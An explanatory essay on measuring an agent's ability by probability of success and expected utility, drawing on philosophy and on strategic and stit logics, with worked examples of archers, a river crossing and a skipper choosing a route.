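# Measuring an Agent's Ability by Probability of Success and Expected Utility

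## What does it mean to measure an ability?

An ability is an agent's power to do something, such as serve a tennis ball or win a game of chess. Philosophers and logicians have mostly treated an ability as something an agent either has or lacks. A measure of ability instead assigns a number, which may be the probability that the agent reaches its goal or the average value to the agent of the outcomes when it pursues that goal.

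Two archers have both hit a target before and will both hit it again, so in one ordinary sense each of them can hit it. But one hits it nine times in ten and the other once in ten. Anyone picking a team would want to know this difference, which the word "can" does not express.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, uses archers and weather forecasters to argue that abilities come in degrees, and she compares talk of ability with the word "tall". How much height a person needs to count as tall depends on the conversation: a tall two-year-old is much shorter than a tall basketball player. Similarly, an Olympic coach and a parent at a village fair could agree on how often the weaker of two archers hits the target but disagree about whether she "can" hit it. A measure of ability is then something like height in centimetres. It records the agent's position on the scale but doesn't determine how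 high that position must be for us to say that she "can" do something.

Almost every general ability seems to come in degrees. Jaster finds it hard to think of an exception, even among very basic actions. A child may need to grow stronger before she can reliably push a stiff button, and a patient recovering from a stroke may gradually get better at raising a finger.

### General and specific ability

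A number for an ability means little unless we know which circumstances it covers. Philosophers distinguish general ability, what an agent can do across a wide range of circumstances, from specific ability, what it can do now, in its present circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, substantially revised 2025) gives the example of a trained tennis player. At the service line, with racquet and ball in hand, she has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one, because she still has her training. Obstacles inside the agent can also remove a specific ability. Someone who has learned to cycle but now has a broken leg keeps the general ability to ride and temporarily lacks the specific one.

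Having a general ability requires more than succeeding once by a fluke. Jaster quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré on a typist who claims she can type sixty words a minute. The typist means that she normally succeeds when she tries. "Normally" is already a rough frequency, so the general sense of ability is fairly easy to express as a number.

Whether specific ability comes in degrees is less obvious. The philosopher John Maier holds that in given circumstances an agent either has an action open to it or doesn't, so only general ability comes in degrees. Jaster disagrees. She imagines two pianists who are equally good in general, one of whom is shaky from too much coffee. The shaky pianist can still play a difficult piece here and now, but less well, and Jaster concludes that this pianist has the specific ability to a lower degree.

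Jaster's case concerns how well the pianist plays, which is different from how likely she is to get through the piece. A specific ability can have a probability of success between 0 and 1, as long as the "present circumstances" leave the outcome open. Whether they do depends largely on how much detail they include. If the description of an archer's situation includes every gust and every tremor of her hand, and the laws of nature are deterministic, then her probability of hitting the target is either 0 or 1. If the description includes only "a windy afternoon, twenty metres, her usual bow", the probability can be in between.

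### Two standard analyses

On the conditional analysis, the older of the two standard philosophical accounts, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. The idea dates back at least to David Hume in 1748, and G. E. Moore gave it its influential modern form in 1912. Both wanted to show that a person could have acted otherwise even if earlier causes determine everything. The analysis gets many ordinary cases right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two counterexamples. In one, from Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he seems to lack an ability that he has under the analysis. In the other, a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she surely had the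 ability to make a putt like that. A defender can answer that the analysis covers only specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that occasion, and that she still had the general ability.

According to the possibility analysis, an agent has an ability if and only if it performs the action in some accessible possible world. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is accessible if it meets a further condition, which differs between accounts. Peter van Inwagen counts a world as accessible if it shares the actual past and the laws of nature. David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer let the context of speech determine which worlds are accessible. For example, if a thief has taken Jane's bicycle, she counts as able to ride when the speaker ignores the theft, but not when the speaker holds it fixed. The conditional analysis is arguably a special case in which the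 accessible worlds are those where the agent tries and everything else stays as close as possible to how things actually are.

Neither analysis captures the difference between the archers well. The possibility analysis implies that both can hit the target, because it requires only one accessible world with a hit, and even the weaker archer has some of those. The conditional analysis gives an answer that changes from shot to shot. The better archer had the ability on the nine shots that hit and lacked it on the tenth, and the weaker archer had it once. Counting these verdicts would show the difference between the archers, but the counting is not part of the analysis. Jaster lists the treatment of degrees as a problem for both analyses.

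### Strategies and possible futures

Logicians who study systems of several interacting agents approached ability through plans instead. They use "strategy" to mean a plan that specifies what the agent does in each situation it can tell apart from others. If the agent can't tell two situations apart, it has to do the same thing in both.

A possible future is one complete course of events compatible with the agent following a given strategy. A strategy usually has many possible futures, and *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (Werner, 2025) gives several reasons why. The world may be indeterministic. Even if it is deterministic, the agent may not know the world's exact state, so the same action could lead to different outcomes. Other agents also act at the same time. For example, a basketball player who never misses when alone on the court may well miss with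 a defender in front of him.

Werner builds his theory of ability on a hypothesis that he calls simple: an agent can achieve a goal if it has a strategy that leads to the goal. Most of the work is in the words "has" and "leads to", and he defines a whole family of "can" operators by reading them in different ways. (An operator here is a piece of logical notation that turns a statement of the goal into a statement about what the agent can do.) The plainest is the "objective can". Write Π for the set of the agent's possible strategies and π* for the set of possible futures of a strategy π. Then the agent objectively can achieve a goal if and only if

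there is a strategy π in Π such that the goal holds in every future in π*.

"Objective" means that the judgement comes from outside the agent, perhaps from someone who knows more than it does. The strategy only has to be logically possible, whether or not the agent has the skill to carry it out. In the rest of this report, "guaranteed ability" means having a strategy that reaches the goal in every possible future.

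Matching pennies illustrates the definition. Two players each put down a coin, and one of them, Ann, wins if the coins show the same face. If Ann sees the other coin first, she can tell two situations apart and has two choices in each, which gives her four strategies. One of them, matching the other coin, wins in every possible future, so Ann objectively can win. If she has to play blind, she has only two strategies, heads and tails, and each loses in some possible future, so she can no longer win in this sense. Her physical abilities are the same in both games, but she needs information about the other coin to have a winning strategy. Werner uses the game to make this point about information, along with the case of someone who wakes in an unfamiliar hotel room and finds the light switch.

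The definition is far too strict for the archers. Suppose an archer chooses where to aim and when to release, and the wind and small movements of her hand determine the rest. Whatever the better archer chooses, the arrow misses in some possible future, so no strategy guarantees a hit. She therefore does not objectively have the ability to hit the target, and neither does the weaker archer. This would be true even if the better archer hit the target 999 times in a thousand, because a strategy must succeed in all its possible futures.

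The possibility analysis can be too weak a test of ability, while guaranteed ability can be too strict. An archer passes the possibility analysis if she hits the target in at least one possible future, and both archers do. She has guaranteed ability only if she hits it in every possible future, and neither archer does. Nearly everything that people do with some skill and some risk succeeds in some futures but not all.

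The strict standard is right for some settings. In *What agents can probably enforce*, Bulling and Jamroga (2009) start from Alternating-time Temporal Logic, a well-known logic of strategic ability in which a group of agents can bring something about only if it has a joint strategy that works against the worst possible response from everyone else. They call this attitude "all-or-nothing" and accept it for life-critical systems, security protocols and space missions, where nothing may go wrong. In many other cases, they argue, a reasonable likelihood of success is good enough, and a finer measure of success is needed to compare strategies. Werner drops the requirement of certainty because he thinks acting with only a probable outcome is the most common case in everyday human action.

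### Probability, utility and expected utility

The finer measure uses the probabilities of a strategy's possible futures. Each probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely that future is, and together they add up to 1. When there are finitely many futures, the probability of any event is the sum of the probabilities of the futures in which it occurs. A strategy's success probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the futures in which the agent reaches its goal.

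Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Werner follows the usual convention that positive numbers are gains, negative numbers are losses, and zero is neither. The expected utility of a strategy is the average utility of its possible futures, with each future weighted by its probability.

Suppose the better archer enters a contest in which a hit wins her a prize worth 10 to her and a miss loses her an arrow worth 2. The day may be calm or gusty, and she may hit or miss, so her strategy, "aim at the centre and release when steady", has four kinds of possible future.

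| Possible future | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, hit | 0.76 | 10 | 7.60 |
| Calm, miss | 0.04 | −2 | −0.08 |
| Gusty, hit | 0.14 | 10 | 1.40 |
| Gusty, miss | 0.06 | −2 | −0.12 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 8.80 |

Her success probability is 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.9, and her expected utility is 8.8. This is what she would average over a long run of such contests, though no single shot brings her exactly that amount. The weaker archer has a success probability of 0.1 and an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so on average she loses by taking part.

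The same table shows the difference between general and specific ability in numbers. Calm days have a total probability of 0.8 and gusty days 0.2. The archer's chance of a hit is therefore 0.76 / 0.8 = 0.95 on a calm day and 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7 on a gusty one. The figure of 0.9 covers her usual mixture of days, so it may be the wrong one to use on a particular afternoon. A claim about someone's probability of success is incomplete unless it includes the circumstances.

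Success probability depends on the archer, her strategy and her surroundings. Expected utility depends on these and on the stakes. If the value of an arrow falls from 2 to 1, the weaker archer's expected utility rises from −0.8 to 0.1, though her aim hasn't improved. Expected utility is therefore better than success probability for deciding whether she should enter the contest, but worse for judging how good a shot she is.

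### Where the measured notions come from

Werner names two abilities of this kind. "Probabilistic ability" attaches a success probability to "can", and "utilitarian ability" attaches a utility, in one version an expected utility. "Utilitarian" here means only that the definition uses utilities, and doesn't refer to the moral theory. Both notions appear in one short section of a long paper about how agents communicate and cooperate.

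The paper is dated 2025, but its ideas are older. Werner adapted it from an earlier text, listed in his references as "Logical Foundations of Distributed Artificial Intelligence", his chapter in a 1996 volume edited by G. M. P. O'Hare and N. R. Jennings. For the underlying strategic theory of ability, he cites his own papers from 1990 and 1991.

Researchers in other fields developed related measures separately. In logic, Bulling and Jamroga replaced the all-or-nothing operator with one that specifies a minimum level of success. In philosophy, Jaster proposed the "success view", on which having an ability means succeeding in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations. That share is not necessarily a probability, because counting situations can give a different answer from weighting them by likelihood. Philosophers also disagree about whether a mere chance of success counts as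 an ability at all. Werner gives two reasons for defining the measured operators. They are more realistic than a plain "can", and they are useful for studying power, because what one agent can bring about affects who depends on whom.

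## How is ability defined by the probability of success?

Werner defines probabilistic ability in one line. An agent can achieve a goal α with probability p, at a given time in a given course of events, if and only if

there is a strategy π in Π such that Σ p(K) = p, where the sum runs over every K in π* ∪ α(π*).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The goal, written as a sentence that is true in some futures and false in others |
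| Π | The set of the agent's possible strategies |
| π* | The possible futures of the strategy π |
| α(π*) | The futures in π* in which the goal holds |
| K | One possible future |
| p(K) | The probability that K is the future that actually comes about |
| Σ | "Add up" |
| ∪ | Union: everything that belongs to at least one of two sets |

Taken literally, the formula doesn't work. Every future in α(π*) is already in π*, so the union of the two sets is π*, which contains all the futures of the strategy. Their probabilities add up to 1, as Werner assumes when he later defines expected utility. The sum is therefore 1 for any goal, so an archer with any strategy could hit the target with probability 1 and could also miss it with probability 1.

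Werner's intention is clear from the words around the formula. He defines α(π*) just before it, which would be pointless if the sum ran over all the futures anyway. The same union sign appears in his later definition of probabilistic intentions, where he explains in prose that he is adding up "the probabilities where α holds". So the sum should run over α(π*) alone. (Writing ∩, for the futures that the two sets have in common, instead of ∪ would have the same effect.) With this correction, the sum is the success probability of the strategy:

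S(π, α) = Σ p(K), where the sum runs over every K in α(π*).

For the better archer in the contest, α(π*) contains the calm hits and the gusty hits, so S is 0.9, as before.

If a strategy has finitely many futures and each has a probability above zero, then S equals 1 exactly when the goal holds in all of them, so guaranteed ability is the special case where p = 1. With infinitely many futures, S can equal 1 even if the goal fails in some of them. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will get heads with probability 1, but she has no guaranteed ability to get heads because in one possible future the coin lands tails forever.

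### Best success probability and threshold ability

The corrected formula is also a problem because it requires a strategy with a success probability of exactly p, and most agents have many strategies. The archer who hits nine times in ten by aiming at the centre can also shoot into the ground, which gives her a probability of 0. If she tosses a coin to decide between the two, her probability is 0.45. With a suitably biased coin she could get any value between 0 and 0.9, so the definition gives a whole set of numbers when we wanted one. It also implies that she "can" hit the target with probability 0.45, which is a strange thing to say about a good archer.

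One repair is to take the highest number in the set. This is the agent's best success probability:

V(α) = the maximum of S(π, α) over all strategies π in Π.

For the better archer V is 0.9, and the option of shooting into the ground no longer matters. V depends on what we put into Π, which could contain every logically possible strategy or only those the agent has the skill to carry out.

The other repair replaces "exactly p" with "at least c". An agent then has threshold ability at level c if and only if it has an available strategy with S(π, α) ≥ c. Bulling and Jamroga's operator also uses a threshold, but it includes a prediction of how the other agents will behave.

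These repairs almost always agree, in that an agent has threshold ability at level c when V is at least c. They differ only if there is no highest probability of success. Suppose a player must announce in advance how many times she will toss a coin, and she wins if at least one toss lands heads. With n tosses she wins with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which can be as close to 1 as she likes but never exactly 1. We can then let V be the lowest number that no strategy exceeds, which is 1 here, but the player still lacks threshold ability at level 1.

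V is a number between 0 and 1, but it is not itself a probability. For any single strategy, the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1. But an agent's best success probabilities for a goal and for its opposite can come from different strategies. The archer can hit with probability 0.9 and can miss with probability 1, so the two add up to 1.9. The excess over 1 is the gap between her highest and lowest chance of a hit, so it measures how much her choice matters. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3, her best success probabilities for rain and no rain are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1 because nothing she does affects the weather. A high V may therefore have nothing to do with the agent, as with a sunrise tomorrow, for which her best success probability is practically 1.

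### Crossing a river in two turns

The archer's strategy is a single act, but a strategy can also specify what to do after a setback, and this can change which first act is best. Suppose a traveller has two turns to cross a river and can use only a bridge or a ford. The bridge gets her across with probability 0.7, but if it collapses, her attempt is over. At the ford, she gets across with probability 0.6, the current pushes her back to the bank where she started with probability 0.3, and it sweeps her away with probability 0.1.

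We can find her best strategy by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. If she is on the starting bank with one turn left, her best move is the bridge, which gives her a 0.7 chance of success. The ford gives her only 0.6, because she can't try again if the current pushes her back. On the first turn, the bridge again gives her 0.7. If she takes the ford, she crosses at once with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.3 she is back on the bank, where the bridge gives her 0.7. Her total chance with the ford is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81.

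| Strategy | Success probability |
|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 0.7 |
| Take the ford; if back on the bank, take the ford again | 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 |
| Take the ford; if back on the bank, take the bridge | 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81 |

Ability in this sense belongs to strategies, and a single act contributes to it only as part of one. The bridge is the traveller's most reliable single act, with a 0.7 probability of success, but her best strategy starts with the ford. Measuring her ability by the bridge alone would therefore underestimate it. If she starts with the ford, her probability of success is 0.78 or 0.81, depending on what she does if the current pushes her back.

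The same calculation works for any number of turns. If Vₙ is her best success probability with n turns left, then V₁ = 0.7 and each later Vₙ is the larger of 0.7 and 0.6 + 0.3 × Vₙ₋₁. Three turns give 0.843 and four give about 0.853. The values never exceed 6/7, or about 0.857, because the river may sweep her away each time she enters the ford. At a threshold of 0.8, she is able to cross with at least two turns but not with one. At a threshold of 0.9, she is unable to cross however many turns she has.

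Backward induction is also much quicker than listing every strategy. An agent that may face ten different situations, with two options in each, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies. Backward induction needs only ten comparisons, one for each situation.

This assumes that the agent can tell the situations apart. If the cold water leaves the traveller so dazed that she doesn't know, whenever she stands on the bank, whether she has already tried the ford, she must do the same thing on both turns. "Ford, then bridge" is no longer one of her strategies, and her best success probability falls from 0.81 to 0.78, although the river and her strength haven't changed.

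### Thresholds do not add up

Suppose a courier has a strategy, taking the motorway, that delivers a parcel on time with probability at least 0.9 and keeps the van undamaged with probability at least 0.9. The parcel is late with probability at most 0.1 and the van is damaged with probability at most 0.1, so the probability that something goes wrong could be as high as 0.2. We can therefore be sure only that the strategy achieves both goals with probability at least 0.8, which doesn't establish that he can do both at level 0.9.

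The true figure may be higher. If the only mishap is a crash that both delays the parcel and dents the van, the figure is 0.9. If delay and damage are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. We can't tell from the two separate figures which case we are in. In general, if a strategy reaches one goal with probability at least c and another with probability at least k, it reaches both with probability at least c + k − 1.

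The loss grows with every added goal. If there are ten equally likely futures and each of ten goals fails in a different one, the strategy reaches each goal with probability 0.9 but never reaches all ten together.

Guaranteed ability doesn't have this defect, because a strategy that reaches each of two goals in every future also reaches both together in every future (1 + 1 − 1 = 1). But even guaranteed abilities don't combine when the goals need different strategies. A walker at a fork may be certain to reach the mill by noon if she goes left and the inn by noon if she goes right, but she can't reach both by noon. To find out whether an agent can reach two goals together, one therefore has to treat them as a single combined goal and calculate its best success probability directly.

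### Seeing to it that something happens

Stit logic (short for "sees to it that") is another formal approach to ability. Its basic formula, [stit]α, describes what an agent is doing now. It is true when the agent's present choice guarantees α, whatever the other agents choose at the same moment.

Logicians turn "sees to it" into "is able to" by adding the diamond, ◇, which means "it is possible that". The formula ◇[stit]α therefore means that it is possible for the agent to see to it that α, that is, some choice open to the agent guarantees α. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains that the term for this power in classical stit theory is "causal ability". It has the same structure as Werner's objective "can", since both require a choice that succeeds in every one of its outcomes. Stit logicians disagree about how to express that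 the agent also knows which choice will work.

Plain stit logic can't describe an action that fails, because the basic statement involves a guarantee. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, considers this highly unrealistic and introduces a weaker operator, [stit≥c]α, which means that the agent makes a choice it believes has at least probability c of bringing about α. (He writes "xstit" because in his version a choice takes effect in the next state.) As far as he knew, nobody had combined stit logic with probability before.

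Broersen assumes that an agent is never mistaken about its own choice but can be mistaken about the choices of others. In one of his examples, a man chooses to open a door. The man knows what he is choosing, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone on the other side is choosing to keep the door closed. But someone is, so he fails to open it.

The chance of success is calculated from the agent's subjective probabilities, which express its own beliefs. Suppose the man gives a probability of 0.05 to someone holding the door shut and 0.1 to damp having jammed it. Broersen allows for a special agent called "nature", so the damp can count as a choice too. He also assumes that agents choose independently, which lets us multiply their probabilities. The door opens in only one of the four combinations of what the other person and nature do, so the man's chance of success is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This makes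 [stit≥0.8] true of his choice and [stit≥0.9] false. If the door opened in several combinations, we would add their probabilities.

The statement with 0.8 remains true even if the door stays shut, because it concerns what the man believed about his choice. The person on the other side may be equally confident that the door will stay shut. Each of them then sees to it, with a chance of at least 0.8 by his own estimate, that he gets the result he wants. Plain stit logic rules out such a pair of statements, because two agents can't guarantee opposite results.

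When c is 1, Broersen's operator coincides with plain [stit]. For this to hold, he has to require that an agent gives a probability above zero to every choice that another agent really has. Otherwise someone could be certain of success while another agent was still able to stop him. The drawback is that if the other person can hold the door, nobody can be completely sure that they won't. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) instead let an agent believe something with probability 1 and still revise that belief after learning something to which it had given probability 0. Ordinary probability theory doesn't define how to do this, so they start from conditional probabilities (the probability of one thing given another).

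An agent with at least a 0.8 chance of success also has at least a 0.7 chance. Broersen includes this among his principles, but his 2011 report prints the condition backwards, so that a chance of at least 0.7 would imply a chance of at least 0.8. A later version of the logic corrects this and also includes the c + k − 1 rule for combining goals. In *Probabilistic stit logic and its decomposition* (2013), Broersen separated the operator into two parts, one about plain "seeing to it" and the other about degrees of belief.

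Putting the diamond in front of the new operator gives ◇[stit≥c]α, which says that the agent has a choice that it believes will bring about α with a probability of at least c. This is threshold ability, except that the probabilities are the agent's own. Werner's p(K), by contrast, is the probability that the future K will actually come about. The two can differ greatly when an agent is overconfident. If a guard always holds a door shut, a man who gives himself a 0.95 chance of opening it has the ability at level 0.9 according to his beliefs, but almost no ability in Werner's sense. Subjective probabilities suit Broersen's purpose, which is to describe what agents attempt and what we can hold them responsible for, but they are a poor guide to what an agent can do unless its beliefs are accurate.

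### What it is to attempt something

Broersen uses chances of success to define an attempt. He rejects counting every choice with some chance of success as an attempt, because a choice with a 0.3 chance of bringing about α has a 0.7 chance of bringing about the opposite, and would be an attempt at both. An attempt also doesn't need a high chance of success, since buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot even though it will almost certainly fail.

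He concludes that attempts are comparative. A choice is an attempt at α if and only if no other choice open to the agent has a higher chance of bringing about α, and at least one has a strictly lower chance. So no choice is an attempt at both α and its opposite. Such a choice would have to give α both the highest and the lowest available chance, but then every choice would give α the same chance, and none would give it a strictly lower one. The definition also implies that an agent that guarantees α, when it could have chosen not to, attempts α.

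When an agent attempts α in Broersen's sense, it makes a choice whose chance of success, calculated from its own beliefs, is V(α), the highest available to it. V(α) is therefore how likely the agent is to succeed if it tries. This is the conditional analysis of ability with a probability in place of "would". An agent can attempt α only if some of its choices give α a higher chance of success than others, so nobody can attempt to make the sun rise.

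However, the definition is stricter than the ordinary idea of trying. Someone who buys one lottery ticket when she could easily have bought two hasn't maximised her chance of winning, so by this definition she hasn't attempted to win. The same is true in the river example if we treat each of the traveller's strategies as one large choice. If she knows the odds and takes the bridge because she hates cold water, her chance of crossing is 0.7 when it could have been 0.81, so she doesn't count as attempting to cross, though she is plainly trying to. V may therefore be higher than the rate at which people succeed when they try in the ordinary sense, because they often try without doing everything they could.

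The definition can also be too broad. It doesn't mention what the agent wants, so a choice may count as an attempt at something that is only a side effect. In *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, Broersen describes a man who drinks ten beers and drives home carefully. The man believes that he has a 0.4 chance of being stopped by the police and a 0.1 chance of hitting someone. He could instead avoid both risks, perhaps by taking a taxi. Broersen adds a third option that makes a bad outcome as likely as possible, to show that the driver is negligent but isn't attempting to hit anyone. Without this option, driving would give the highest available chance of hitting someone, so the definition would count it as an attempt to do so. But whether the man is attempting to hit someone shouldn't depend on whether he had a more dangerous option.

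### Luck and responsibility

Broersen tells the driver's story with two endings. In one, the police stop the man after a kilometre and he pays a fine of 300 euros. In the other, he kills someone crossing the road after a kilometre and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. His choice and the risk he took are the same in both. It seems that people are to blame only for what they control, yet we blame the second driver more. Philosophers call this problem "moral luck".

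Broersen's answer uses the lower-bound operator. He defines a moral prohibition as a ban on any choice that the agent believes has a probability of at least k of producing the bad outcome. The driver breaks the ban when he makes such a choice, even if he gets home without meeting anyone. On this account there is no moral luck. Legal prohibitions, as Broersen models them, depend on the outcome, partly because courts can't inspect what a person believed about the risk. He suggests that moral luck seems real to us because we are used to judging by legal standards.

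Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* uses probabilities to decide who is responsible for an outcome that has already happened. Streit holds an agent responsible if and only if it had an available action that would have made the outcome less likely. Unlike Broersen, he treats the probabilities as objective.

In one of his cases, Alice and Bob have to shoot an innocent person. Each can secretly load a blank or a real bullet. One bullet might kill the victim, and two certainly will. Both load bullets and the victim dies. Earlier definitions in stit logic made an agent responsible for an outcome if it guaranteed the outcome when it needn't have, or if it could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen. Alice meets neither condition. Her bullet didn't guarantee the death, and a blank wouldn't have guaranteed survival, because Bob's bullet might have killed the victim anyway. The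 same is true of Bob, so on these definitions neither is individually responsible.

Probabilities give the answer most people would expect. Suppose a single bullet kills with probability 0.5. Given that Bob loaded a bullet, Alice raised the probability of death from 0.5 to 1 by loading one too, so she is responsible, and by the same reasoning so is Bob. This calculation holds Bob's actual choice fixed, but we could also average over what he might have done. If he loads a bullet half the time, the victim dies with probability 0.75 when Alice loads a bullet and 0.25 when she loads a blank, so she is again responsible.

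Streit defines a version of responsibility for each way of calculating and argues that neither is correct in general. Holding the others' actions fixed makes more sense if the agent knew what they would do, and averaging makes more sense otherwise. The earlier definitions are special cases in which one of the two probabilities being compared is 0 or 1.

This kind of responsibility depends on the gap between the chance an agent gave an outcome and the lowest chance it could have given it. Avoiding the outcome is a goal like any other, so the lowest chance is 1 minus the agent's best success probability for avoiding it. Streit counts any gap above zero as enough. A woman who invites a friend to dinner makes it slightly more likely that he will have a car accident that evening, and if he has one, she is responsible under this principle. Streit deliberately omits another traditional condition,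 that the agent acted freely, but adding it wouldn't exclude her, since she invited him freely. Requiring a minimum gap would exclude her, but it would add another threshold that someone has to choose.

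## What changes when costs and benefits are counted?

Success probability treats every success as equally good. A skipper who always gets her cargo to port has a success probability of 1, whether her ship arrives sound or with a torn hull and a large repair bill. Werner therefore defines further "can" operators that include the utility of reaching the goal. That utility depends on the agent, the course of events and the time, so reaching port on Monday can be worth more than reaching it on Friday.

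### Three versions of "can"

Werner's pessimistic operator looks at the worst thing that can happen while the agent succeeds. An agent can achieve a goal α with pessimistic utility u if and only if

there is a strategy π in Π that reaches α in every possible future, and u is the lowest U(K) for any K in π*.

Here U(K) is the agent's utility from pursuing the goal if the future K comes about. Werner also takes the lowest value over the later times at which the agent might reach the goal, but this makes no difference if K already includes that time. He calls u a pessimistic but safe assessment, because the agent will do no worse than u, whether u is a gain or a loss.

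The optimistic operator, which Werner calls unsafe, is the same except that u is the highest U(K). This value is the greatest gain the agent could hope for or, if every future is bad, the smallest loss.

The expected operator uses the average and drops the guarantee. An agent can achieve α with expected utility xu if and only if

there is a strategy π in Π that brings about α with some probability p, and xu = Σ p(K)U(K), where the sum runs over every K in π*.

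None of these definitions requires the agent to use its best strategy. If the skipper has one route whose worst outcome is worth 2 and another whose worst outcome is worth −50, then she "can" reach port with a pessimistic utility of 2 and also with one of −50. Werner's probabilistic "can" has the same problem, and we can fix both by taking the highest value that any of the agent's strategies gives.

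| Repaired measure | Strategies considered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Those that guarantee α | The highest of their worst cases |
| Optimistic | Those that guarantee α | The highest of their best cases |
| Expected | All in Π | The highest of their expected utilities |

The expected operator has a further gap. Werner requires the strategy to "force" the goal with probability p, but he sets no minimum for p, and p doesn't appear in the resulting "can" statement. Every strategy reaches the goal with some probability, even if that probability is 0, so the requirement excludes nothing. A skipper who never leaves harbour, and gains and loses nothing, therefore "can" deliver her cargo with an expected utility of 0. (The printed formula for forcing also has the same slip as his probabilistic "can".)

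### Safe, Fast and Gamble

The three measures can lead to three different choices. Suppose the skipper has three routes:

- **Safe** follows the coast. She always arrives, and the trip is worth 2 to her.
- **Fast** crosses a reef. She always arrives, and with probability 0.9 the trip is worth 10. With probability 0.1 the reef damages the hull, and the repairs bring her utility down to −50.
- **Gamble** goes through a northern strait, which is free of ice with probability 0.6. If it is open, she arrives before her competitors and the trip is worth 20. If it is frozen, she sails home with her cargo unsold, which is worth 0.

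| Strategy | Success probability | Worst case | Best case | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast | 1 | −50 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 |
| Gamble | 0.6 | excluded | excluded | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 |

Pessimistic and optimistic ability exclude Gamble because it doesn't guarantee that she reaches port. Her pessimistic ability is 2, from Safe, and her optimistic ability is 10, from Fast. Her expected ability is 12, from Gamble. Success probability ranks Safe and Fast equally and Gamble last.

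A single strategy's expected utility lies between its lowest and highest utilities, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. Fast, for example, has an expected utility of 4, which is between −50 and 10. Werner says that expected ability lies between pessimistic and optimistic ability, but the skipper's expected ability of 12 is higher than her optimistic ability of 10.

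This happens because the expected measure covers more strategies. If it covered only the routes that guarantee arrival, it would give 4, which is between 2 and 10. If all the measures covered every route, they would give 2, 12 and 20, which is again the order that Werner describes. The comparison doesn't make sense for some agents. The archer in the contest had an expected utility of 8.8, but no strategy guarantees her a hit, so she has no pessimistic or optimistic ability to compare it with.

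Werner adds that a careful pessimist won't rely on expected utility, because even an unlikely disaster can happen. But the pessimistic measure doesn't depend on how likely the disaster is. If the reef damaged only one hull in a million, Fast would have an expected utility of almost exactly 10. Its worst case would still be −50, so the pessimist would still take the coast for a utility of 2, a choice few skippers would agree with.

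### Success probability as a special case

We can get success probability back from expected utility by counting every success as 1 and every failure as 0. The failures then drop out of the sum:

Σ p(K)U(K) over every K in π* = Σ p(K) over every K in α(π*) = S(π, α).

The highest expected utility is then V(α), the agent's best success probability.

These utilities also connect the pessimistic and optimistic measures with older ideas of ability, provided the measures cover every strategy. A strategy's worst case is 1 exactly when it reaches the goal in every possible future, which is the condition for guaranteed ability. Its best case is 1 when it reaches the goal in at least one possible future, which is close to the possibility analysis.

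The values needn't be 1 and 0. If every success is worth a and every failure is worth b, then

expected utility = b + (a − b) × S(π, α).

In the archery contest, a was 10 and b was −2, so the better archer's expected utility was −2 + 12 × 0.9 = 8.8. As long as a is greater than b, a strategy with a higher success probability also has a higher expected utility. Expected utility can therefore rank strategies differently from success probability only if some successes are better than others or some failures are worse than others. The utilities of the skipper's successes range from −50 to 20, so her least reliable route can have the highest expected utility.

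### Wanting something more

As with the archers, expected utility can change when only the stakes change. If the value of arriving first rose from 20 to 40 for the skipper, her expected ability would double from 12 to 24, but it would be odd to say she had become twice as able to reach port.

Caring more about arriving first can even make her arrive less often. If arriving first were worth only 5, Gamble would have an expected utility of 3, so she would choose Fast and be certain to arrive. When arriving first is worth 20, she chooses Gamble and fails to arrive four times in ten.

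In *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, Braham (2004) distinguishes power, the ability to force an outcome, from success, which is getting what one wants. He gives the example of a slave who always gets what he wants because his preferences always match his master's, but who may have no power.

In a chapter written with Manfred Holler, Braham applies this distinction to indices of voting power, which measure how much a committee member's vote can change the result. Critics had objected that the classical indices ignore what voters want and therefore miss how they interact strategically. Braham and Holler answer that power is a potential that people have whether or not they want to use it. They base power on the "game form", which includes the players, their options and the resulting outcomes, but not the players' preferences.

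This is a good argument against using utility as a measure of ability, but it doesn't show that costs are irrelevant. Suppose two climbers always reach the summit, but one is home by lunch while the other takes two days and loses a toe to frostbite. Both have a success probability of 1, yet most people would call the first the better climber, regardless of how much either wants to reach the top.

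We can keep this information by reporting the success probability and the costs separately, with the costs in their own units, such as days, money or injuries. We can also make the cost part of the goal, by asking how likely the skipper is to reach port on terms at least as good as a stated level.

| Goal | Best route | Best success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reach port | Safe or Fast | 1 |
| Reach port with a utility of at least 2 | Safe | 1 |
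| Reach port with a utility of at least 10 | Fast | 0.9 |
| Reach port with a utility of at least 20 | Gamble | 0.6 |

This table shows what she can achieve and how reliably, without averaging good and bad outcomes. If we used days or money instead of utility, the table wouldn't depend on her preferences. The drawback is that it gives several numbers for her ability instead of one.

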